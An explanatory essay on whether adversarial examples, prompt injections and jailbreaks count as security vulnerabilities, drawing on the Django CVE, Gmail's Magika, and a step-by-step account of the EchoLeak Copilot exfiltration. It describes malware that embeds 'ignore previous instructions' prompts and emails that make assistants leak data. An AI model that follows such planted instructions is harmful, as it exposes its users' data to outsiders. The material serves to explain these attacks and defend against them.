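# Whether AI-specific vulnerabilities fit traditional security threat models and vulnerability classification

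## What do "threat model" and "vulnerability" mean in computer security?

Computer security is the practice of protecting computer systems and the information they hold from people who would misuse them. Since the late 1990s, security practitioners have kept a public list of software flaws called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Typically, someone reports a flaw privately, the vendor confirms it, the flaw gets a number, a category and a severity score, and users install a patch. Machine learning systems often fail in ways this process wasn't designed to handle. For example, a chatbot gives out instructions that its developer trained it to withhold, or an image classifier mislabels a photograph after someone has changed a few pixels. Security teams and vendors have to decide which of these failures are vulnerabilities in the established sense. Much of the disagreement is about what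 "threat model" and "vulnerability" mean.

### The parts of a threat model

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of the types of weakness that cause vulnerabilities. In one of its examples, a website stores many users' items in one database table. Logged-in users can search for an item by name, and the site should return only their own items. A user named wiley wants to see everyone's items.

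This is enough to fill in a threat model. The asset, the thing worth protecting, is the other users' data. The attacker is wiley, an ordinary account holder. His capabilities are modest. He can type any text into the search box, but he has no administrator's password and no access to the server. A trust boundary runs between his browser and the site's code. According to teaching material from Tufts University, data that crosses such a boundary may need to be checked or blocked. The security policy, the rule about who may do what, is that users see only their own items. This is a policy even if the site's owner never wrote it down.

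Some engineers use the term more narrowly. A message in *Possible new IAB program on Internet trust model evolution* (2020), a discussion among Internet standards engineers at the IETF, cites an older definition in which a threat model describes only the capabilities that designers assume an attacker has. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Overview of Threat Modeling* (2025), a textbook chapter, takes the wider view. Its method is to map the whole system, including its users, components, resources and trust boundaries, and then work out what can go wrong and what to do about it.

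Under either usage, a threat model deliberately leaves some things out. The Wisconsin chapter compares it to catching an evening flight from an airport 150 miles away. Leaving five hours early covers heavy traffic or a flat tyre, but not every mishap on the same trip, and the traveller accepts that. The Internet's designers made a similar choice in 2003. *Internet Threat Model Evolution* (Arkko and Farrell, 2020) recounts that they assumed the computers at both ends of a conversation had not been compromised, because protecting a conversation is extraordinarily hard once an attacker controls one end. Attacks outside the threat model can still happen, but the designers did not promise to protect against them.

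The site builds its database query by pasting whatever wiley types into a command in SQL, the language that most databases use. He types `name' OR 'a'='a`. The quotation mark after "name" closes the search text early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since a always equals a, the condition now holds for every row in the table, and the site returns everyone's belongings. This is called SQL injection. A variant in the same CWE entry adds a delete command, which empties the table on some databases.

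Security people sort such harms under three goals: confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes confidentiality as keeping to the authorised restrictions on who may see information, and integrity as guarding information against improper change or destruction. Availability means that people who are entitled to use a system can reach it when they need it. Reading other users' rows breaks confidentiality, while deleting them breaks integrity and probably availability.

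### What counts as a vulnerability

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in the version that took effect that August, define a vulnerability in two parts. The first concerns security goals and covers any weakness that an attacker could use against a product to cause "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". The second covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

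The rules do not specify whether a flaw must satisfy both halves or only one. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which republishes CVE records and adds details to them, reads the definition strictly. It states on its *Vulnerability Metrics* page that a flaw with no effect on any of the three goals should not have a CVE record. The rules give some support to a looser reading, since their examples of a security impact include a violation of security policy alongside greater access for an attacker and reduced availability.

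*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses only the policy half as its definition of a vulnerability. It takes this definition from the CERT Coordination Center, a long-established centre for handling vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University. The paper also quotes the CVE rules of that time, which disclaimed any strict definition and left most decisions to the organisations that assign CVE numbers.

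None of this matters for wiley's attack, which both exposes private data and breaks the site's policy. When a chatbot writes something its developer has forbidden, however, it breaks a rule of some kind without leaking private data, changing any record or stopping the service. If a vulnerability requires harm to a security goal, there is no vulnerability here. If breaking a security policy is enough, the answer depends on whether the developer's rule was a *security* policy or just a statement of how the product should behave.

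### One bug from report to patch

A real SQL injection in Django shows how the routine works in a case that suits it. Django is a free framework for building websites in Python. Developers write Python, and Django produces the SQL. When a search has several conditions, Django joins them with AND, OR or XOR ("one or the other") and stores that word in an internal setting called `_connector`. Until November 2025, Django did not check the setting's contents. Some sites passed a visitor's search fields to Django as one bundle of names and values. A visitor to such a site could add a field named `_connector` and fill it with SQL.

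Somebody using the name cyberstan found this and told the Django team. Under its security policy, the team asks for such reports by private email, with a short description, a minimal working demonstration and the versions tested. Reporters are asked to leave out severity scores and any verdict on whether the issue is a vulnerability, because the security team decides both. The team aims to settle every report within 90 days. According to the CVE Program's official record, *CVE-2025-64459* (2025), Django received and confirmed the report on 20 October 2025. That date looks too late, because Walls (2025) thanks cyberstan for the report in a patch dated 24 September. The patch, *File CVE-2025-64459.patch of Package python-Django.41426*, is a copy of the fix in a Linux distributor's archive and has a different CVE number in its text.

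Confirming the report required a judgement about policy as well as a test. The same Django document rejects reports in which a website's developer has failed to clean up a visitor's input. If a developer passes a visitor's text to `extra()`, a function that accepts raw SQL, Django does not count the result as a vulnerability, because that function gives the developer full control of the query. The `_connector` bug also let a visitor's text run as SQL, but it counted as a vulnerability because, under Django's existing policy, preventing it was Django's job rather than the developer's.

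The bug next received a CVE number, a shared identifier that vendors, scanning tools and system administrators use to refer to the same flaw. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign these numbers, each within a defined scope, and many are vendors who number the flaws in their own products. Spring and colleagues counted about 120 CNAs in 2020. The CVE Program counted 480 when it admitted the Django Software Foundation, shortly before this bug became public. As a CNA, Django could both assign the number and publish the record. It reserved CVE-2025-64459 on 4 November and published the record the next day.

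The record lists the bug under CWE-89, the catalogue's entry for SQL injection. A CWE entry describes a recurring kind of programming mistake, while a CVE number identifies one such mistake in particular versions of a product.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) then rates severity from 0 to 10. The score in this record, 9.1, came from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and counts as "critical", the band that starts at 9.0. CISA derived it from eight ratings. An attacker can reach the flaw over a network, with little difficulty, without an account and without tricking any user, and the effects stay within the vulnerable component. The other three ratings cover the security goals, with high impact on confidentiality and integrity and none on availability. Django used its own three-step scale and rated the bug "high", as it does SQL injection in general. NVD stresses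 that CVSS measures severity, not risk. In the Django record, for example, the score is critical, but CISA's entry of 6 November listed no exploitation.

NVD used to add its own score to every record. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in April 2026 NIST, which runs the database, stopped routinely scoring records that the CNA had already scored (NIST, 2026).

Django's patch adds four lines of working code to one file. The code lists the permitted values of `_connector` (AND, OR, XOR or nothing) and raises an error for anything else. A new automated test sets the value to "evil" and checks that the error appears. On 5 November, Django issued three corrected releases and a public advisory in which it named the flaw, thanked cyberstan and urged everyone to upgrade.

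The whole affair went smoothly because several things were true of the bug that nobody had to stop and think about:

- It had a cause that someone could locate. A check was missing at a known place in a known file.
- The steps were repeatable. The same input to the same version gives the same result on the reporter's computer and on the security team's, which is why Django can insist on a working demonstration.
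- The record could list affected versions: 5.2 before 5.2.8, 5.1 before 5.1.14 and 4.2 before 4.2.26. An administrator only has to compare version numbers. (Django did not examine older releases that it no longer supports, and warned that they might be affected too.)
- One vendor was responsible. The team that received the report also owned the code, assigned the number and wrote the patch.
- Anyone could check the fix. Because the new code rejects everything outside a short list, it blocks every malicious value of that setting, including ones that no attacker has yet thought of.

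Many ordinary software flaws lack one of these properties. Some appear only when two operations run in a particular order, so a demonstration may work only once in fifty attempts. Spring and colleagues point to flaws in communication protocols, which every product that follows the protocol inherits, and to CVE-2004-2761, which covers a weakness in MD5, a method for computing digital fingerprints of files. No patch to MD5 could remove that weakness, because it lay in the mathematics. Spring and colleagues also distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which leaves the code in place and reduces the harm. So an AI flaw does not fall outside the system just because it lacks one of these properties, though flaws that lack several at once are harder cases.

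### Trained models and five ways they fail

A programmer can read Django's source code and see which rule was missing, but a trained model offers nothing comparable to read. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) contrasts instructions that people write explicitly with the "probabilistic rules" that AI systems learn from large amounts of data.

A model of this kind is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and slightly adjusts each weight to reduce the error. It repeats this with a vast number of examples. An image classifier takes in the pixels of a picture and produces a score for each possible label, and the label with the highest score becomes its answer. A language model takes in text and produces a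 probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Ordinary software loads the model's weights, passes inputs to the model and acts on its outputs. Flaws in this software fit the usual routine for handling vulnerabilities well. Spring and colleagues cite a memory error in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, that received a CVE number like any other software flaw. Behaviour that comes from the weights is harder to fit, because no single number in them means "stop sign" or "refuse this request". Five such behaviours come up repeatedly.

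An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gives an output the model's makers would call wrong. The classic case is an altered photograph that looks unchanged to a person but gets a different label from an image classifier.

Prompt injection happens when a language model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its developer or user. For example, an assistant that summarises email might forward the inbox to a stranger because one of the messages contained an instruction to do so.

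A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. For example, the user might present a forbidden request as a scene in a novel.

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact, such as a citation to a court case that never took place.

Harmful output is dangerous, abusive or discriminatory content, whether or not anyone attacked the model to get it.

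A threat model needs an attacker, but not all of these behaviours involve one. Someone has to craft an adversarial example, a prompt injection or a jailbreak. A hallucination can mislead a user who asked an honest question, even though nobody intended harm, and harmful output can arise in the same way. People also disagree about whether such failures are a distinct kind of vulnerability or old harms with a new cause, so "flaw" is a useful neutral word for any reported fault whose status is unsettled.

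### Two meanings of "probabilistic"

People often explain the trouble with AI flaws by saying that models are probabilistic. The word covers two separate facts, which cause different problems.

A model learns its behaviour from statistical patterns in its training data, and its developers measure its quality as an average over many test cases, such as getting 95% of photographs right. Nobody specified what the model should do with each possible picture, so when it gets one wrong, the cause is hard to find. A fix is also hard to check, because retraining the model on one bad picture changes the weights that handle all the others.

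The other fact is that the program running a language model usually picks each next word at random, favouring words to which the model gave higher probabilities. Suppose that, after a dangerous request, the model gives a probability of 0.97 to words that open a refusal and 0.03 to words that open a helpful answer. About three runs in a hundred will then begin a helpful answer, even though the request and the weights are the same every time. Developers can make the program always take the likeliest word instead. That removes most of the variation, though small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the choice when two words are almost equally likely.

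An image classifier is usually probabilistic only in that it learned from data. It may report that a picture is "87% likely" to show a cat, but it gets that figure from a fixed calculation, so the same pixels and weights produce the same scores, and the same wrong label, on every run. A researcher can email an adversarial picture to the vendor and expect the vendor to see the error on the first attempt, as with Django's bug. A jailbreak may not reproduce on the first attempt, so a vendor who tries the prompt once and gets a refusal has learned very little about whether the report was right.

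## Is an adversarial example a security flaw?

A vendor who tests a reported adversarial image sees only a wrong label. Every classifier mislabels some images, so the vendor has to decide whether this error is a security flaw or an ordinary mistake.

### The definition and a worked example

Call the classifier f, and call a picture that it labels correctly x. Another picture, x′, is an adversarial example if

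f(x′) ≠ f(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The model labels x′ differently from x even though x′ lies within a small distance ε (epsilon) of x. One common measure of distance is the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, no pixel's brightness may change by more than 0.01. Another measure is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changes.

The definition assumes that such a small change can't alter what the picture shows. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, makes this explicit by comparing the model with a separate function, the ground truth, which gives the right label. Nobody can write that function down for photographs, so people decide the right label by looking at the picture.

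Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed with simple arithmetic why such pictures exist. Take a model with 1,000 inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. Some weights are positive and some negative, and their average size is 0.1. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 0.4. An attacker who knows the weights lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.01, and raises every input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change takes only about 0.001 off the score, but all 1,000 changes push the same way:

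0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0

The score drops to −0.6 and the model outputs "dog", though no single change is large enough to see. The score moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs, so the same ε moves the score further on larger pictures. If each input instead went up or down at random by the same amount, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.03.

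Goodfellow and his co-authors tried this on a simple model of the same kind, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model got 1.6% of ordinary digits wrong, but 99% wrong when they shifted each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction. The shift is visible, but people can still read the digits.

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, so the attacker computes a gradient instead. For each pixel, the gradient shows whether a small increase or decrease would raise the model's error, and how fast. The attacker then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the error. A shift of 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave one photograph.

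Researchers dispute whether the arithmetic of the simple model also explains deep networks. Goodfellow and his co-authors thought that deep networks fail because they behave almost linearly around each picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that networks were unusually non-linear in the adversarial directions. On either account, the cause is the function that the model learned. The code that multiplies, adds and compares with zero is correct, and a reviewer could read all of it without finding a missing check. Nobody could add a check by listing the permitted photographs, the way Django's developers could list the four permitted values of `_connector`.

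CERT/CC, the coordination centre whose definition of a vulnerability rests on security policy, has nevertheless published a vulnerability note on the problem. It places the vulnerability in the algorithm, so the note covers classifiers trained by gradient descent in general rather than certain versions of one product. It also warns that the impact varies widely with the model's purpose and the system around it. (CWE has an entry for weaknesses of this kind too, CWE-1039.)

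### Which mistakes break a rule?

In the SQL injection example, the policy was that users see only their own items. A similar policy for an image classifier is hard to write. A model with 95% accuracy would violate "Label every picture correctly" on 5% of pictures, even without an attacker. "Give the same label to every picture within ε of a correctly labelled one" is precise, but it reflects how researchers define the problem, not what users care about. A photo app's users would be just as annoyed by a wrong label on an unaltered picture.

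*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) made this point with the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified pictures until the model gets one wrong. Any model that makes errors is open to this attack. Many proposed defences against small changes to pictures made it easier, because they raised the error rate on unmodified ones.

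Their main complaint was about the attacker. Well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules: the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may move it by at most ε. Gilmer and his co-authors went looking for real products in which an attacker would face such a limit. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes no person could detect | None found |
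| A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or refilmed to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks or sounds ordinary to people nearby | A disguise worn past a face-recognition camera and human guards |
| Anything that carries the required content or still does its job | Spam, malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face held up to a stolen phone |

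The usual road sign example, in which someone subtly changes a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it, is unconvincing as a security threat because a person who wants to cause a crash has simpler options. They can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. Designers of self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind blows them over.

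ε is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible, yet it counts as a large change by the usual measures. Gilmer and his co-authors also tested the best defence then available for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its own limit of 0.3 per pixel. They ignored the limit and scribbled freely on the background, leaving the digit readable. The defended model's accuracy fell to zero. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) still found it unclear, two years later, how the standard rules applied to deployed vision systems.

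Goodfellow co-authored both this critique and the 2014 paper, and he recorded a partial dissent in the critique. He argued that, for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. A model that mislabels one photograph in twenty is imperfect, but an attacker can plan an attack around a method that produces a wrong label for almost any photograph on demand. That seems right to me as an engineering matter, but the argument still requires a system in which the wrong label benefits the attacker.

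### What attackers have been doing

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) asked in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* whether anyone outside research uses these methods. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks.

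A 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors had similar results. The winning team needed 320 queries to the detector and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on adversarial machine learning. Real systems also have more parts than a research model. Apruzzese and colleagues report that Facebook's spam detection has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, and that a spammer has to get past all of them, often without prompt feedback about what worked.

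The phishing evidence has a gap because the researchers studied pages that the detector was unsure about. The detector would confidently label a well-made adversarial page harmless, so their sample would exclude it. The researchers acknowledge that some attackers may compute gradients, though nobody can yet prove it.

Two papers suggest that attackers still have easier options than adversarial examples. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) judges gradient attacks impractical against systems that monitor network traffic for intruders, because outsiders can't see the model's gradients or query it freely. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) examined 6,420 malicious packages from npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and found that 80.3% used no evasion technique. That figure may be too high for malicious packages in general,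 since the sample excludes any that nobody has caught.

All this is a good reason for a security team to work on something else first, but a weaker reason to deny that the flaw is a vulnerability. The CVE definition depends on whether an attacker *could* use a weakness, and Django's bug qualified without any recorded exploitation.

### When the model is the security control

The objection about missing policies is much weaker when a system relies on a model to keep attackers out. Gmail, for example, has an obvious rule that malware shouldn't reach the inbox. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues worked with Google engineers to see whether adversarial examples could break that rule (*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, 2025).

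Gmail first checks an attachment for signs of known malware. If it finds none, it works out the file's type and sends the file to a specialised scanner, because running every advanced scanner on every file would be too slow. A model called Magika does part of this sorting. The researchers targeted Magika rather than the scanners. They altered malicious files so that Magika misclassified them and, for example, a PDF went to a scanner built for Windows programs. Changing 13 bytes was enough to cause a misclassification in 90% of cases. With Gmail's permission, they also built samples that got past the entire pipeline, sending malware only to themselves.

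This attack did use gradients. Google had published Magika, and Gmail ran the same weights, so an attacker could work out the changes on their own computer. Here the adversarial method was easier than the usual ways of disguising malware from an advanced scanner.

The size of the change hardly matters in this setting, because a malicious file with 1,000 altered bytes is still malware if it runs, and no person inspects the bytes. Nasr and colleagues counted the altered bytes mainly to show how difficult the attack was and to compare defences. After they strengthened the model, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Google put the new version into Gmail.

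The same misclassification can be a known limitation of a model and a vulnerability in a product built on it. Magika's developers never promised that it would withstand attack, and they openly invited people to attack it, so fooling it with a doctored file does not by itself break a security promise. Inside Gmail, the same wrong answer helps malware get through a security check. Django similarly leaves website developers responsible for using `extra()` safely.

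The Gmail case fits the policy part of the CVE definition better than the harm part. Misrouting a file doesn't itself expose or damage anything, and the harm comes later, if the recipient opens the attachment. Fooling a face recognition system leads to harm more directly. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) lists mobile payments among the uses of face recognition, and a stranger who passes as the phone's owner has defeated the login.

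Even security controls make ordinary mistakes, though. Every spam filter lets some spam through, and nobody expects each missed message to get a CVE number. Gilmer and colleagues note that companies often deploy statistical malware detectors assuming that a motivated attacker can fool them. By Goodfellow's distinction, one missed message is an error, while a method that gets most malicious files past a check looks much more like a bypass.

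How much a bypass matters also depends on what happens after the model makes its decision. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled nearly everyone, including IT experts, while most people easily spotted others. The detector had missed both kinds, but only the convincing pages were likely to lead users to give away their passwords.

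Malware authors have begun to target models that analyse their code, using text rather than gradients. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware sample containing a prompt for any AI analyser to ignore its previous instructions. This failed against some of the models the researchers tried, and the sample looked like a prototype. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) reports spyware that opens with text apparently meant to make a language model refuse or lose track before it reaches the malicious code. This can work on a carelessly built scanner that feeds the start of a file straight to a model, but conventional checks still catch the code.

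### Why language models are harder to pin down

The ε rule has faults, but it gave researchers a problem they could state exactly. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) defend it on those grounds in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. A model that fails under tiny changes will also fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions, so resistance to tiny changes is necessary for security but not sufficient. After a decade of work, this narrower problem remains largely unsolved. The best-known defence, adversarial training, adds adversarial examples to the training data, which reduces the errors but doesn't eliminate them.

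Even stating the problem is difficult for a language model. An image attack has to start from a particular picture and stay close to it, since replacing a cat with a dog and getting the label "dog" isn't an attack. But a developer may want a chatbot never to give instructions for making a bomb, whatever the prompt. There is no original prompt to stay close to, so a limit ε on the size of the change has no meaning. The attacker can write a story, spread a request over many turns or add pages of irrelevant text. If the weights are public, the attacker can also retrain the model.

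A successful attack on a language model is also harder to recognise. An image label is right or wrong, but whether an answer is harmful depends on its content and on who is judging. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, and Rando and colleagues point out that many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it's useless. Some other "successes" are trivial because the model only repeats harmful text that the user has just typed in.

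They also argue that "never produce this" is hard to define, let alone test, because a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and combine the answers. This is their reply to the view that language models make the task easier because a developer only has to prevent certain outputs, not get every answer right. Prompt injection is a partial exception because the attacker's goal is often concrete, such as making an assistant send an email that its user never authorised, and anyone can check whether the email was sent.

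## Are prompt injections and jailbreaks the same kind of problem?

Prompt injections and jailbreaks both use text to get a language model to do something its developer didn't want. Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that he kept seeing people use it to mean jailbreaking. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his distinction. Prompt injection requires an application that combines its developer's trusted instructions with untrusted text from somebody else. Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the safety filters built into the model itself, and it doesn't require that combination.

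### Attacker, victim and boundary

Suppose an employee asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. In one of them, a stranger tells the assistant to send him the company's files. The stranger is the attacker and the employee is the victim. The boundary separates mail that anyone can send from data that only the company's staff may see. This is close to wiley's attack on the shared database, since the stranger reaches other people's data by putting a command in a place meant for content.

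Suppose someone uses a made-up story to get instructions for a poison from a chatbot. The attacker is the user, who is allowed to use the chatbot. He has broken the developer's rule, but he hasn't entered anyone's account or read anyone's files. If the poison hurts somebody, that person will be outside the system. *Beware EviLLM* (2026), a paper on attacks against code-writing models, remarks that it is often unclear who the victim of a jailbreak is.

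| | Prompt injection through content | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone who writes text that the model will read | The user |
| Who is harmed | The user or the user's organisation | Often nobody identifiable, otherwise outsiders |
| Boundary crossed | Between untrusted content and the user's data and permissions | Between what the model can produce and what its developer allows |

The middle column describes indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's text arrives inside a web page, email or document. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) contrasts this with direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the text into the application and overrides its developer's instructions. In direct injection, as in a jailbreak, the attacker is a user, so the attacker's identity alone is not enough to distinguish them.

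*SoK* (2026), a study of prompt injection techniques, separates them even then. It defines an injection by its method, overriding the instructions of an application or a user. It defines a jailbreak by its target, the model's safety training. A customer who gets a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor has carried out an injection, even though the answer is harmless. Someone who uses role-play to get forbidden content from a model with no developer instructions has carried out a jailbreak but not an injection, because there were no instructions to override.

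Other writers define the relationship differently. OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software security risks, treated jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in its 2025 guidance. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says a jailbreak can be either a kind of injection or the goal of one. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats them as successive stages of one attack. An injection puts the attacker's text into the model's input, and a jailbreak then frees the model from its constraints so the attacker can do more with it.

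Prompt injection and jailbreaking can occur together. For example, a stranger's email could contain a jailbreak. But when people use "prompt injection" for both, a security team that receives a report with that heading can't tell whether an outsider read a customer's files or a user made a chatbot swear.

### Why a model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Databases have a good remedy for wiley's attack, called a parameterised query. The site's developer writes the SQL command in advance, with a placeholder where the search text will go, and the site hands the command and the text to the database separately. The database treats the text purely as a value to look for. If wiley types his fragment of SQL, the database searches for an item with that peculiar name and finds nothing. The developer doesn't have to predict what an attacker might type, because nothing in that slot can become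 a command. (A placeholder can only stand for a value, so it would not have helped with Django's `_connector` setting, which was part of the command itself.)

An email assistant has no equivalent slot. The application puts the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the stranger's message into one long text for the model to continue. Developers can put labels around the message and train the model to favour some sources over others. *SoK* sets out such an order, with the model trainer's rules first, then the platform's instructions, then the application developer's. But the model learns this order only as a tendency, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes the model as settling conflicts between instructions through "learned heuristics rather than hard constraints".

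A strict separation would also hinder useful work. The name of an item in wiley's database never needs to act as a command, but employees sometimes want an assistant to do what an email asks. If an employee says "Reply to Anna and send her the figures she wants," the assistant has to read Anna's message and do part of what it says. It has to judge which sentences in the message the employee meant it to act on.

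In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that the familiar comparison with SQL injection is dangerous. He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published the post in December 2025. He worries that the word "injection" will lead experienced web developers to expect a fix like the parameterised query. In one of his examples, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and an applicant hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him. The recruiter thinks of the CV as data, but the model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

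David C prefers to describe the model as a confused deputy, an established term for a program that an attacker tricks into using permissions the attacker lacks. For example, a stranger can't open a company's files, but the company's email assistant can. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable". He therefore advises them to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what the model can do when they do.

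One rule he likes is that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. After reading a stranger's email, the assistant could do no more than the stranger could. This would stop the theft of the files, though it would also stop the assistant from checking those files to answer a perfectly innocent question from a new customer. If a system can't tolerate the risk that remains, David C thinks it may be a poor use for a language model. (How well particular defences work is a separate question.)

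He uses "worse" in his title partly because of the history of SQL injection. It peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases but few of them were protected against it. A decade of break-ins led to safer defaults. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of application, and he fears a similar wave of breaches if they don't design for prompt injection.

*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues that the problem is less new. It says the industry never eliminated SQL injection either, but learned to manage it. The Django bug shows that SQL injection flaws do keep appearing. But Django's patch blocked every malicious value at once, while a developer who learns of one successful prompt injection has no comparable way to block all the other wordings. This difference supports the NCSC's argument.

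The confused deputy idea explains the stolen files well, because the assistant has access that the stranger lacks. It explains the poison instructions less well, because a plain chatbot has no access to anyone's files or accounts and gives the user only text.

### EchoLeak, step by step

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Security, an AI security company, spent about three months working out how it operated, according to Fortune (2025). They found a way for an outsider to steal data through it, named it EchoLeak, and reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025.

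Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, set out a threat model that would look familiar to any security engineer. The attacker wants information from inside an organisation. He can't log in or put questions to Copilot, but he can send an employee an email. The employee uses Copilot for normal work, and Copilot can read whatever the employee can read. The attack then went like this:

1. The attacker sent an email that contained instructions for Copilot. It also mentioned a subject that the employee was likely to ask about, such as staff onboarding.
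2. The employee later asked Copilot about that subject. Copilot searched for relevant material and retrieved the attacker's email.
3. The model followed the instructions and picked out sensitive information from the material it had in front of it.
4. Copilot's answer included a reference to an outside address, with the stolen information written into it. The employee's software contacted that address automatically, which delivered the information to the attacker.

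Researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on a link, though he did have to ask Copilot a question. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* explains that anything Copilot had loaded to answer the question was at risk, including the chat history and any files it had fetched.

Most of the EchoLeak case fits the established routine for handling security vulnerabilities. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) lists prompt injection and jailbreaking together among AI vulnerabilities that often fall outside traditional threat models, but EchoLeak falls inside one. It involved an outside attacker and an organisation that lost control of its data. The security policy was also clear, since strangers are not supposed to read a company's internal files. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025 and assigned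 it CVE-2025-32711. It published the advisory in June and reported that no customers had been affected.

The public record, which the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) reproduces, classifies the flaw as information disclosure. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 and NVD at 7.5. Both assumed a serious loss of confidentiality, with no login or action by the victim needed. Much of the gap arises because Microsoft judged that the attack reached beyond the vulnerable component and NVD judged that it did not. Microsoft also counted a small effect on integrity. The disagreement about reach is understandable, because Copilot had permission to read the files, and the harm came from combining that permission with a stranger's instructions and a route out of the organisation.

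The cause fits less comfortably than the harm. Microsoft filed the flaw under CWE-74, which covers a failure to neutralise "special elements" in text that one component passes to another. In wiley's attack the special element was a quotation mark, and a program can find quotation marks and make them harmless. The EchoLeak email contained ordinary prose. Its author wrote it as though to the human recipient and never mentioned Copilot or AI, as SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports, and that was enough to get it past a filter that Microsoft had built to catch prompt injections. (CWE also has a more specific entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427.)

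Microsoft's remedy also differed from Django's. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip certain links and images from incoming mail, and reported options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. These changes make it harder for an attacker's text to reach the model and for data to leak out, but they don't train the model to distinguish a colleague's request from a stranger's command.

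Researchers have since found similar weaknesses elsewhere. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on a ChatGPT research tool that a user had connected to Gmail. An email with hidden instructions made the tool find sensitive messages and send their contents to the attacker. The attack worked every time in the researchers' controlled tests. The tool sent the data from the provider's servers rather than the user's computer, so the user's employer might have found no trace of it in its own logs. In August 2026, the United Nations University reported the third major Copilot flaw that the security company Varonis had found that year. Microsoft had fixed that flaw, but Copilot still could not reliably tell text meant for reading from text meant as a command.

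### First on the list, with few recorded incidents

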